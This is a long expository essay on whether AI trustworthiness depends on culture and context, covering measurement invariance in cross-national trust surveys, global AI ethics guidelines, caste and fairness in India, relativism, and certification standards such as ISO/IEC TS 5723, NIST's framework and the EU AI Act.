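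Underlying trust is the attitude researchers want to measure but can't observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose trust is at zero, a reference point the researchers choose. The error covers whatever else affects a particular answer, such as a misread question, and averages out over many people.

Suppose a question has a loading of 0.8 in both Norland and Sudland, but its intercept is 3.0 in Norland and 3.6 in Sudland, where it is polite to sound a little more positive. If average trust is 1 in both countries, the average answer is 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 in Norland and 3.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.4 in Sudland. The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from how people answer. Even if Sudlanders' average trust were only 0.5, their average answer would be 4.0, which is still higher than Norland's.

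Unequal loadings cause a different problem. Suppose both intercepts are 3.0, but the loading is 0.8 in Norland and 0.4 in Sudland, perhaps because the Sudland translation uses a vaguer word. If average trust is 2 in both countries, Norland scores 4.6 and Sudland 3.8. If it is −1 in both, Norland scores 2.2 and Sudland 2.6. So which country looks more trusting depends on the level of trust, even when that level is the same in both. If a new law raised trust by one unit in both countries, the score would rise twice as much in Norland, and people might wrongly conclude that the law had worked twice as well there.

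Researchers can't detect either problem with a single question like the one in Japan and the UK, because many combinations of intercept, loading and trust would produce the same average. Asking several questions about the same attitude helps. If Sudlanders really trust AI more, their answers should be higher on all the questions, and most of all on those with the largest loadings. If their answers are higher on only one, something about that question is probably the cause.

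### Three levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, and each level permits more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The structure of people's answers, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How trust relates to other things, such as age or use of AI |
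| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

To test for these levels, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check after each step how much worse the model fits the answers. One common measure is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 means the countries differ too much.

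Problems with a questionnaire can arise even at the first level. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, a study of China and the United States, included questions about trust in unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends. The answers were much less consistent with each other in the American sample. The paper suggests that Chinese people tend to see such acquaintances as a middle group between close family and strangers, while Americans may judge a distant cousin and a casual friend by different norms. If so, the average of those answers measures one attitude in China and a mixture of attitudes in America.

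### Tests of AI questionnaires

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a four-statement questionnaire about attitudes to AI on 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 10. The questionnaire measures whether people feel positive about AI, which is not quite the same as trust.

| Statement | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
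| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Poles were more positive on some statements and Britons on others. Their averages across all four statements are almost identical, at 5.46 for Poles and 5.48 for Britons. Americans scored higher than Poles on all four, by 1.31 points on future use and about half a point on each of the others.

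The questionnaire had configural invariance but only partial metric invariance, because the loadings matched only after the researchers let the one for the statement about humanity differ between countries. When they also forced the intercepts to be equal, the fit index fell by 0.025, so scalar invariance failed. Talik and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the three countries' general attitudes to AI. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that people with the same attitude will get the same score in any of the countries, apart from the statement about humanity, but that would require the equal intercepts that the test ruled out.

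*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas, 2025) tested a questionnaire about trust itself. The researchers showed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia a two-minute video about facial recognition in China and London, and asked how they would view such a system in their own country. Eleven statements covered the system's competence, its benevolence, its risks, and the legal and technical safeguards around it. Three more statements measured trust.

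The researchers had to drop two of the eleven statements before comparing countries. One was "I must be cautious when using facial recognition systems". In Estonia, people's answers to it closely followed their answers about risk in general, with a reliability of 0.84 out of 1, but in Mongolia the reliability was 0.00. Some Mongolians may have thought people should be cautious with any new technology, even a safe one.

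The researchers then compared ten pairs of countries. They treated each score as a weighted sum of answers and checked whether one country's weights would give much the same scores in the other. Three pairs passed on all five scores: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Malaysia and Mongolia. The other seven failed on one to three scores, most often on trust.

Passing this test is weak evidence that two countries' scores are comparable. It means only that the researchers did not detect a difference, and with 107 to 133 people per country they could easily have missed one. Brazil and Estonia each passed with Singapore but failed with each other, which could not happen if a pass meant that the scores worked identically. Some of the failures may also be false alarms, although 10 of the 50 individual checks failed, more than the two or three expected by chance. The method also doesn't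 compare intercepts, so even a pair that passed could have the problem of the 3.0 and the 3.6.

The study's most practical finding depends on these comparisons. In Singapore and Estonia, trust depended more on whether people thought the system was competent than on whether they thought it was benevolent. In Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, benevolence mattered more. Beltrão and colleagues suggest that designers could emphasise technical standards in the first two countries and support for users in the other three. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the six pairs of countries that show the contrast, Brazil and Singapore, passed the test. Competence mattered significantly more in Singapore than in Brazil, but the difference for benevolence narrowly missed significance.

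A scale for chatbots and other generative AI did somewhat better. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 22 statements, ranging from "The AI is reliable" to "AI is my close friend", and tested them on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The scale's structure and loadings matched between the two countries. The intercepts matched only after the researchers let some of them differ by country, so the scale had partial invariance. It passed every invariance test between men and women.

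Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scale has measurement invariance across cultures, which claims too much. They also sorted respondents into six types by score and report that Chinese respondents were more concentrated in the largest type, people with high trust who see little risk. The sorting depends on how high people's answers are, so unequal intercepts could explain part of that difference.

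### Trust and distrust in the same score

Even within one country, a single score can combine two attitudes, trust and distrust. The questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI dates from 2000 and was designed for automated machines. It has seven statements that express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five that express distrust. Many researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all twelve, which makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust.

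In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trust questionnaire measures one attitude or two, using answers from 1,485 people living in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. A model with a single attitude fit the answers poorly, with a fit index of 0.887. A model that separated trust from distrust reached 0.952, although by another measure it still missed the limit the researchers had set. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, whereas the questionnaire's creators had reported a nearly perfect −0.95 or −0.96.

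A combined score could therefore hide a large difference between countries. Suppose few Norlanders have ever used a chatbot, and they average 2 out of 7 on both trust and distrust. Sudlanders use chatbots every day and have learned to rely on them for some tasks and doubt them for others, so they average 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. With the distrust answers reversed, both countries have a combined score of 3.67. A company that saw only this score might run the same campaign in both countries, when it should be helping Norlanders try chatbots and improving the ones Sudlanders already use.

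Scharowski and colleagues recommend always reporting trust and distrust scores separately, but acknowledge that the split may come partly from the wording, because people can misread or skip negative statements. Someone who agrees with almost any statement would also score high on both trust and distrust, and this habit may be more common in some countries than in others. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) are more positive about the same questionnaire. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, they find it a valid and reliable measure of trust across a range of AI applications, though often too long for repeated use.

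The experiment did not compare countries, but its design would suit a comparison. The American participants gave the accurate chatbot an average of 4.57 for trust and the inaccurate one 2.00, a difference of 2.57. If researchers showed the same videos in Sudland, the Sudlanders' intercept would affect both of their ratings equally, so subtracting one from the other would remove it. Comparing the two countries' differences would then require only metric invariance. The researchers still couldn't say which country's people trust AI more, but they could say where people distinguish more sharply between a good system and a bad one. That comparison is more useful to anyone who wants people's trust to match what a system can do.

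### Partial invariance and alignment

Researchers can sometimes compare average trust between countries even if a few questions have different loadings or intercepts in each. Suppose three questions have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.0 in both countries, except that the third question's intercept is 3.6 in Sudland. Average trust is again 1 in both countries. Norlanders average 3.8 on every question, while Sudlanders average 3.8, 3.8 and 4.4. Averaging the three questions puts Sudland 0.2 ahead. A model that lets the third intercept differ compares average trust using only the first two questions, and correctly estimates that it is equal.

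This works because two of the three questions are comparable, but the data can't prove that. Respondents would give the same answers if Sudlanders' trust were 0.75 higher and the first two questions had intercepts 0.6 too low in Sudland. Researchers have to assume that most of their questions work the same way everywhere. If that is true of the generative AI scale, Sun and colleagues' model can estimate whether Chinese or American users trust AI more, even though plain averages can't.

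Adjusting one question at a time becomes unmanageable with dozens of countries. Alignment is an approximate method for such cases. It starts with separate loadings and intercepts for every country, then searches for the average and spread of trust in each country that minimize the overall differences in loadings and intercepts between countries. Some differences remain, and the method is acceptable if there are not too many.

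*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) applied alignment to a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The survey asked about scientists, not AI, but covered far more countries than any of these tests of AI questionnaires. Twelve questions measured how people rated scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance failed. Yang and Ma tried a partial invariance model, but the software could not find a solution. In their main analysis, alignment worked for benevolence and openness but not for competence or integrity, so they had to leave out half of the questions.

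After this, 62 of the 68 countries had a different place in the ranking, and one had moved 15 places. Most of the change came from the choice of questions. Leaving out the six questions without aligning anything also moved 62 countries, and alignment itself then moved 36, by a median of one place across all 68. The broad order remained, with a correlation of 0.97 between the original and final rankings. A reader could reasonably trust the difference between the top and the bottom of such a list, but not between 20th and 23rd place.

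Alignment may have moved so few countries partly because of how Yang and Ma set it up. They had the software minimise the squared differences, which suited their measure of whether alignment had worked. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. In the example with three questions, the software would set Sudland's trust 0.25 too high and spread the remaining differences over all three questions, the same mistake as the plain average. The default setting penalises a single large difference less and would give the two countries equal trust.

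No part of trustworthiness seems to be comparable between countries in every survey. *Cross-Cultural Measurement of Supervisor Trustworthiness*, a study of employees in the United States, Turkey and Singapore, found that questions about a supervisor's integrity had metric invariance, but people seemed to interpret several questions about ability and benevolence differently. When the questions were about scientists, integrity was the only quality that failed in all six versions of Yang and Ma's analysis. Researchers who study AI therefore can't assume that questions from other fields will be comparable between countries without testing them.

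### How strict should the standard be?

Some researchers think the concern is exaggerated. Yang and Ma cite Welzel and colleagues, who argue that comparisons can be valid despite some kinds of imperfect invariance. They also cite a reply by Meuleman and colleagues, who argue that the effects of imperfect invariance on averages and rankings are hard to distinguish from real differences between countries. If countries with higher scores for trust in AI also had more people who say they ask chatbots for medical advice, this would suggest that the scores contain real information. But if both figures came from the same questionnaire, a national habit of giving positive answers could raise them together. Records of chatbot use would be better evidence.

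The size of a gap also matters. In the Polish and American data, the gap between the countries varied by 0.86 points depending on the statement, which is about 10 per cent of the 1-to-10 scale. Japan's lead over the UK was just over 15 per cent of the scale used in that comparison. Variation as large as that in the Polish and American data could explain more than half of Japan's lead, but probably not all of it. Much smaller gaps between countries deserve little attention unless somebody has tested the questionnaire.

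Some questionnaires about trust have passed tests of invariance. In *Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust*, Tan, Schoorman and colleagues (2025) developed five questions about people's general willingness to trust others and tried them on 2,786 working adults in 30 countries. They call it the first such measure shown to be culturally invariant. Across six cultural clusters of countries, they found configural invariance and strong support for metric invariance. They report scalar invariance for nine of the countries, sorted into "tight" cultures, which have strict social norms, and "loose" ones. This supports comparing the two groups' averages, but it doesn't show that the averages of any two of the 30 countries can be compared.

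*The Global Trust Inventory as a "Proxy Measure" for Social Capital* reports "reasonable" scalar invariance for a questionnaire about trust in other people, governments and financial institutions, answered by 11,917 people in 11 democracies. Surveys can therefore achieve scalar invariance, at least among countries with similar political systems. Trust in AI may be harder to measure, because "AI" could make people think of a chatbot in one country and a police camera in another.

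A survey can pass every test and still misstate the difference in trust between countries. If politeness raises Sudlanders' answers to all three questions by 0.6, their answers look exactly as they would if their trust were 0.75 higher. The tests detect questions that work differently from the others, so they can't detect a habit that affects every question equally.

A questionnaire can also leave out things that matter to the people answering it. The questions about scientists came from research on American online samples. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,156 studies and concluded that the perspectives of Western and other rich countries shape the field. Suppose Sudlanders think that a trustworthy company asks the village before it collects anyone's data. If no question mentions this, the questionnaire could have perfect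 invariance and still miss what matters most to them. Researchers would have to interview Sudlanders before writing the questions.

### What a perfect survey would measure

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could compare Norland and Sudland exactly, they would have measured only perceived trustworthiness, not whether the system deserves trust. Ratings in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment closely followed the AI's behaviour, but anyone could see that the chatbot was wrong about the colour of the sky, whereas few Sudlanders could see that the credit model was rejecting seasonal workers who would have repaid.

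Beltrão and colleagues chose facial recognition because no country had yet introduced it widely, so past experience would not affect people's answers. Even if all ten pairs of countries had passed, the scores would have measured people's expectations of a system most of them had never encountered.

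## Are some requirements of trustworthiness the same everywhere?

Some requirements may apply in every country, even if people's expectations of AI differ widely. Many philosophers, lawyers and officials think that some do. They can accept that a sepsis alarm needs a different threshold in each hospital, and that a company may owe villagers a communal consent procedure that it doesn't owe people in a city. They only have to find one requirement that applies in every setting.

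### Failures that disqualify a system anywhere

The easiest examples of requirements that hold everywhere come from a system's purpose. Simion and Kelp's cancer detector, whose designers left out ordinary tumours, is untrustworthy as a cancer detector everywhere. Nobody can defend it by appealing to local values, because anyone who uses a cancer detector relies on it to find cancer.

For diagnostic programs we can even state a minimum exactly. An alarm is informative only if a patient who sets it off is more likely to have the disease than a patient picked at random. By the formula for the share of alarms that are correct, this is true if and only if:

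sensitivity > 1 − specificity

The program must flag a larger share of ill people than of healthy people. This requirement is the same at a specialist clinic and in a village, because it does not depend on how common the disease is. If a program flags 40 per cent of each group, its alarms are no evidence of illness in either place.

This minimum is low, though Epic's first sepsis model came close to it at the hospital where its AUROC was 0.54. Most disputes are about how far above the minimum a system has to be, and that varies with the setting. A program that finds seven tumours in ten may be worth using in a village that would otherwise have no screening, but not in a city where radiologists find nine in ten.

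Other universal requirements concern what people may do to each other. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) uses Michael Walzer's idea of a "minimal universal code", which includes freedom from arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide. Governments accused of violating this code seldom admit it, and those that do seldom cite their culture as a defense. If a program helped a militia find and kill members of a minority, no local norm could make it trustworthy for that minority, even if it worked reliably for the militia.

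### How far official principles agree

Universalists can also point out that official principles for AI look much the same around the world. The best-known comparison, now dated, is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which covers 84 sets of guidelines that governments, companies and other bodies had published by April 2019. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in only six.

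The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, and none came from mainland China. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) partly fills the gap for China, finding that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 overlap substantially with principles from elsewhere, with references to privacy, dignity, autonomy, fairness and transparency.

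The broadest agreement came in November 2021, when 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by acclamation, according to UNESCO. A UNESCO leaflet describes the Recommendation's values and principles as "directed at promoting trustworthiness in all AI systems". Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the Recommendation also explicitly bans using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But it isn't a binding treaty, so governments risk little by agreeing to it, and Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) quotes UNESCO as making states responsible for applying it "at their level".

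Recent Chinese documents also combine common aims with national discretion. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published in English, aims for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* lists equity and respect for sovereignty among the plan's guiding principles. A plan on AI ethics followed in July 2026, under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that this plan asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions" on matters such as managing risks according to their severity.

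The meaning of "trustworthy" in these documents is less clear. Sinocism, a newsletter about China, prints the Chinese text of the 2025 plan with an English translation, which renders the word *kekao* as "reliable" in one sentence and "trustworthy" in the next. The official English version from the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf (2025) uses "secure" in the second sentence. Chinese has a closer equivalent of "trustworthy", *kexin*, but neither sentence uses it. Counts of "trustworthy" in English versions of Chinese policy would therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

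"Controllable" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify who has control. The European Commission's requirement of human oversight includes people's ability to make informed decisions. A government that could switch off any model in the country would have controllable AI even if nobody could appeal against a model's decisions. Chinese officials may still care about more than state control. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that Chinese authorities banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect users' privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the stereotype that privacy matters only in the West. But a government can protect people's data from companies without limiting its own access to it.

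### Is the agreement real?

Jobin and colleagues' counts make the guidelines look more alike than they are. Their category of justice and fairness includes diversity, accessibility, equality and redress, so a document about wheelchair access and one about appeals would both count towards the 68. They acknowledge that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. For example, data protection offices tended to recommend audits while companies tended to suggest technical solutions, which is a difference between kinds of institution rather than between cultures.

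Some of the guidelines also include principles that conflict. Developers who want to remove bias may need larger and more diverse datasets, but giving people more control over their data could make such datasets harder to collect. Two governments could therefore endorse both principles but make opposite decisions about the same hospital database.

"Dignity" is an extreme case. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, reports that people have used it both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly. Supporters might think a robot spares an old man the embarrassment of having a stranger wash him, while opponents might think it deprives him of human company. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* adds that people sometimes use the word as a mere slogan.

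The agreement may not be independent, either, since different groups may be repeating the same source. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* points out that African practitioners gain international legitimacy and economic advantages by using terms such as "explainability" and "robustness". A developer in Windhoek, for example, might put these terms on her website because funders look for them. According to *Whose responsibility?*, a review from an African perspective, global frameworks present principles such as fairness and privacy as universal, although these principles often come from Western, individualistic traditions. The review attributes this to unequal power over who sets standards and who gets consulted.

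The origin of a principle doesn't determine whether it is correct, however. If a Namibian patient has a claim to a program that recognises a rash on her skin, she has it no matter where fairness first appeared in a guideline. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, Donnelly (2007) similarly defends human rights as universal in their function, in international law and as an object of broad agreement, without claiming that every culture has always had them. The imbalance of power is still a good reason to suspect that the lists are incomplete. If people who consider privacy a matter for the group had no part in writing them, nobody may have noticed that group consent was missing.

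Much of the agreement may also have an innocent explanation. An article from United Nations University suggests that the way AI systems work limits how much cultures' values for them can differ. Any system that learns from records of people raises questions about whose records it uses and whom it serves badly. Officials in Nairobi and Oslo could arrive at similar principles without having read each other's documents, because they face similar problems.

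This convergence is some evidence that people everywhere care about similar things, but much weaker evidence that they would judge a given system the same way.

### Culture as an excuse

Universalists also worry that, without common requirements, people can misuse appeals to culture. Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, describes two ways to do this. People can say that the local culture lacks a particular value, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

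Suppose Sudland's interior minister buys a program that identifies everyone who attends a protest. When foreign critics object, she replies that Sudlanders have never cared much about privacy, and cites a survey in which most of them say so. The survey may be accurate, but most Sudlanders don't go to protests, so they can't waive a protection that the protesters need. The minister herself would probably object if somebody published a record of her movements.

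Cao, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that cultural exceptions weaken the whole principle of human rights and particularly harm women, because people invoke tradition to defend many of the practices that deny women freedom. The same could happen with AI if, for example, Sudland's lenders invoked tradition to defend a model that required a husband's agreement.

Many writers think the best safeguard is to judge AI by human rights. Chatham House argues that human rights are specific, internationally accepted and backed by ways to hold people accountable. Human rights also leave room for context. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* points out that courts have long worked out what fairness requires in particular cases, whereas AI ethicists often treat this as a new problem.

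United Nations University's *AI Global Governance Human Rights and AI Ethics* replies that this argument overestimates what the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can do. A hospital can't use the Declaration's thirty articles to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for catching one more case of sepsis. Pak-Hang Wong doesn't think human rights are enough on their own either. Wong argues that supporters of the human rights approach have neglected culture, which leaves the approach philosophically incomplete and may make it hard to apply outside the West. Coeckelbergh explains that part of the problem is that people in cultures that put more emphasis on the community may not consider individual rights so important.

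Some appeals to culture are themselves appeals to human rights, since human rights include cultural rights. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) discusses these rights. A village that objects to a company training a music generator on its funeral songs is using its culture to limit what a more powerful party may do to it, whereas the minister is using culture to remove a limit on what she may do to people weaker than herself. This difference won't settle every case, because a village can also mistreat its own members, but it is a good first check on whether somebody is using culture as an excuse.

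### Fairness in India

Even a universal principle can require very different things in different countries. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on a study of how Indian organisations were using AI and on interviews with 36 academics, activists, lawyers and other experts who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice for at least ten years. It finds that methods for checking fairness often rely on American assumptions about groups, data and remedies.

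Most research on fairness looks at race and gender. In India, a developer would also have to consider caste, a ranked social identity that people have from birth, as well as religion and several other characteristics. Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, are about 17 per cent of the population. The clues that reveal someone's group also differ. American postcodes can stand in for race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Indian surnames, however, often reveal caste or religion. An auditor who checked only race, gender and postcode could therefore miss caste discrimination.

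The data can also be misleading in ways an American auditor might not expect. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time of the study, so they were missing from many datasets. Women often borrowed phones, so one phone's records could describe several people. Some women took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names to avoid bias in credit scoring. A model trained on those records would attribute the women's repayments to men, so the women's attempts to avoid bias could make the model more biased against women.

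Remedies show the sharpest contrast. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups, while the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds of quota. Suppose 1,000 students apply for 100 university places, and the 100 with the highest exam scores include eight Dalits. If a mistake means rejecting somebody in the top 100, a program that admits those 100 makes no mistakes in either group. But if the law gives Dalits at least 15 places, a program that follows it has to reject seven of the other 92 students in the top 100, or 7.6 per cent, and none of the eight Dalits. The lawful program would therefore fail a test that requires equal error rates, which the unlawful program would pass.

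Some of these differences, such as borrowed phones, affect how well a model works but not the standards it should meet. Quotas support the claim that the standards themselves differ, because they change what a fair system has to do. But in both cases, developers need to know a good deal about the country to find out whether a system is fair.

The study also contains evidence for the universalist view. Many interviewees objected that companies give Indians worse products and fewer ways to complain than people in the West. That objection makes sense only if Indians and Westerners have a claim to the same quality of treatment. Sambasivan and colleagues also cite a study of children in seven societies, from Canada to Senegal. Children in all seven came to dislike getting less than another child, but Western children were more likely to dislike getting more as well. The sense of fairness may therefore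 be partly shared and partly local.

### A universal rule with local content

These points suggest a middle position in which one general rule holds everywhere: a system and the people who run it must meet their obligations to those who rely on it. Local facts determine much of what those obligations are. *Glocalization of bioethics* retells the philosopher James Rachels's example of two peoples who both acted out of respect for their dead, one by eating them and the other by burying them. Similarly, Indian quotas and American rules against quotas could both be attempts to keep the circumstances of people's birth from determining their chances in life, although one may be a better attempt than the other.

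Philosophers have proposed more substantial versions. Coeckelbergh cites Martha Nussbaum, who argues that every society must secure a minimum of capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, but may do so in its own way. On this view, a diagnostic program should help people stay healthy wherever they live, but each country could choose whether they receive the results alone, with their families or through a nurse.

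The general rule has almost no content by itself. Telling an engineer to meet her obligations doesn't tell her what they are, and nobody would disagree with it. But the rule does exclude some arguments. A company can't excuse a detector that misses tumours by saying that standards differ in Sudland, unless it can identify something about Sudland that changes what patients there need from the detector.

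### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

Groups can support the same norms for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They cite Charles Taylor's argument that Buddhism and Western philosophies can support the same human rights, even though these traditions disagree about the individual's importance in the universe. They also point out that countries would never have concluded many important treaties if they had needed to agree on ethics first.

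Suppose Norland and Sudland both require a human to review any AI decision to refuse someone medical treatment. Norlanders support the rule because they think each patient has a right to an explanation, while Sudlanders want to protect the relationship between patients and their clinicians. Inspectors from the two countries could use the same checklist for years without discussing their reasons for the rule.

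They might start to disagree when something changes, for example if a hospital proposes to have the reviews done by doctors in another country, who write excellent explanations but never meet the patients. Norlanders might accept this, while Sudlanders would object that it defeats the purpose of the rule. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite a related objection from a critic, Wong (2009), that norms separated from their justifications can become too "thin" to have any real content. They reply that a rule with several independent justifications is more robust, because it can survive if people abandon one of them. The reply works for a rule that stays as it is, but people need their reasons to decide how to extend it to a new case, and AI produces many new cases.

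What people can accept in an overlapping consensus may also differ from what they owe each other. Even if every government agreed to let its police use a face recognition system that often misidentified members of small minorities, those minorities would still have good reason not to trust the system.

### A score that enforces caste

The middle position is hardest to defend where local norms require something harmful. Suppose a website in an Indian city sells landlords a score for each person who applies to rent a flat. The score predicts whether neighbours will complain about the applicant, and it is right nine times out of ten. In one district, many residents expect Dalits to live elsewhere and complain when a Dalit family moves in. The model was given no data on caste, but it has learned to give low scores to people with certain surnames and occupations. The landlords find the scores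 accurate and useful, and the scores fit what most of their neighbours expect.

If the landlords who pay for the score are the only people who rely on it, it seems to meet its obligations, and the general rule would count it as trustworthy. To avoid this, the rule has to include people whose chances depend on the score, whether or not they chose it. A defender of the score could then reply that local norms entitle Dalits to less, so the rule must also require that nobody's interests count for less because of the family they were born into. That is a substantial moral claim whose content isn't left to each culture, so the middle position needs some universal content to give the right answer here.

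An overlapping consensus has the same difficulty. The landlords and their neighbours won't agree to a rule against caste discrimination, so if everybody must agree, there will be no rule. Rawls avoided this problem by seeking consensus only among reasonable views, whose supporters are willing to treat others as free and equal. But this makes equality a condition for joining the consensus rather than a result of it.

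Indians themselves have demanded equality, so outsiders are not imposing it on India. B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), whose ideas still dominate Dalit politics, led a movement against caste, and the quotas in India's constitution are meant to repair some of the harm that caste has done. Some Indians, rather than Indian culture as a whole, demand the score, at the expense of others who have been objecting for generations.

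But the verdict shouldn't depend on those objections. Suppose the Dalits in one town had become so used to exclusion that none of them complained. They would still be unable to rent a decent flat, partly because of the score. A relativist could call the score untrustworthy only by her own standards, not by the town's. That position is consistent, but it gives her no grounds for telling the landlords that they are wrong, which is a serious weakness in a theory.

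A universal requirement still needs the right level of generality. A worldwide ban on giving caste data to AI systems would fail here, because this score uses surnames and occupations instead. It would also do harm elsewhere, because a university with places reserved by caste needs to know applicants' caste to fill them. UNESCO's ban on social scoring might not help, because the website's operator could claim that it rates tenants, not citizens. A better rule would forbid systems that make people worse off because of their caste. Someone who knows the district would then have to work out which systems do that.

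### Is context-dependence itself a universal claim?

Someone who says that trustworthiness always depends on context seems to be making a claim that holds in every context. Critics of relativism often use this kind of argument to show that a view refutes itself.

The claim that AI trustworthiness depends on context can be true in every context without contradiction. Similarly, "The right clothes depend on the weather" is true in every kind of weather, because it is a claim about clothes. The claim about trustworthiness concerns what AI systems must do to deserve trust, and it doesn't imply that its own truth changes from place to place. Someone who held that every statement is true only relative to a culture would have a real problem, since that statement would then be true only relative to some cultures. But someone can think that a credit model can be trustworthy in Norland and not in Sudland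 without believing anything so general.

The word "always" causes more trouble, because it can mean two things:

- For every AI system, at least some of the requirements it must meet to deserve trust vary with the setting.
- Every requirement varies with the setting, so none of them holds everywhere.

The evidence from medicine, language and law makes the weaker claim plausible, at least for systems that people use in many places. The stronger claim is false if even one requirement holds everywhere, and the requirement that a detector's alarms be more accurate than chance seems to do so. Another strong candidate is the requirement that no one's interests count for less because of their birth, although a relativist would dispute it.

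If a system's obligations depend on local facts, some general rule must connect the two, and that rule may be a third requirement that is the same everywhere. For example, written reasons matter more where people have a right to take a lender to court. If the rule also varied between countries, we would want to know why, and the explanation would have to appeal to something more general. Some philosophers, called particularists, reject this reasoning because they think a wise judge can see what each case requires without any general principle. They may be right, but a company that sells one product in fifty countries can't employ a wise judge for every decision, so it will need principles that its staff can apply.

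Some critics of global AI rules seem to reason that because standards differ between cultures, everybody ought to respect the standards of each place. People often confuse this view with context-dependence, but it runs into a problem of self-reference, because "everybody ought to respect local standards" is itself a standard for everybody. If all standards were merely local, a company from a culture that approved of imposing its values on others would be doing nothing wrong by its own standards. Villagers who want a say before such a company collects their data would do better to argue that people everywhere deserve a say in what others do to them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a more careful case, that global rules written without the global South can repeat the injustice of colonial powers, which imposed their own culture and customs.

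## What can a certificate of trustworthiness show, and where is it valid?

A company that sells one product in fifty countries would probably like one certificate that is valid in all of them. Certificates exist because buyers can't check everything. A pharmacy chain can't test the program that screens its job applicants, but it can ask whether someone independent has checked the program against a set of requirements. This check is called conformity assessment, and a certificate records the result.

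If an AI system's behaviour and obligations vary with the setting, an accurate certificate can still be poor evidence for a buyer elsewhere. How useful it is to that buyer depends on what the assessor tested, on whose data, and against which requirements.

### How standards and laws treat context

ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A note adds that the characteristics an assessor has to verify depend on the context or sector, and on the product, data and technology. Requiring verification makes the definition useful for certificates, because it excludes qualities that no outsider could check. Relying on expectations makes it weaker, because a system could meet them and still fail people who expect too little.

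NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It warns that they rarely all apply in every setting, that their importance varies, and that they can conflict. For example, some techniques that protect privacy make a model less accurate when there is little data. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, so two hospitals could follow the framework with equal care and reach opposite decisions about the same program.

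The EU's AI Act is more specific because it is binding. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, lending and policing. Much depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*). The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

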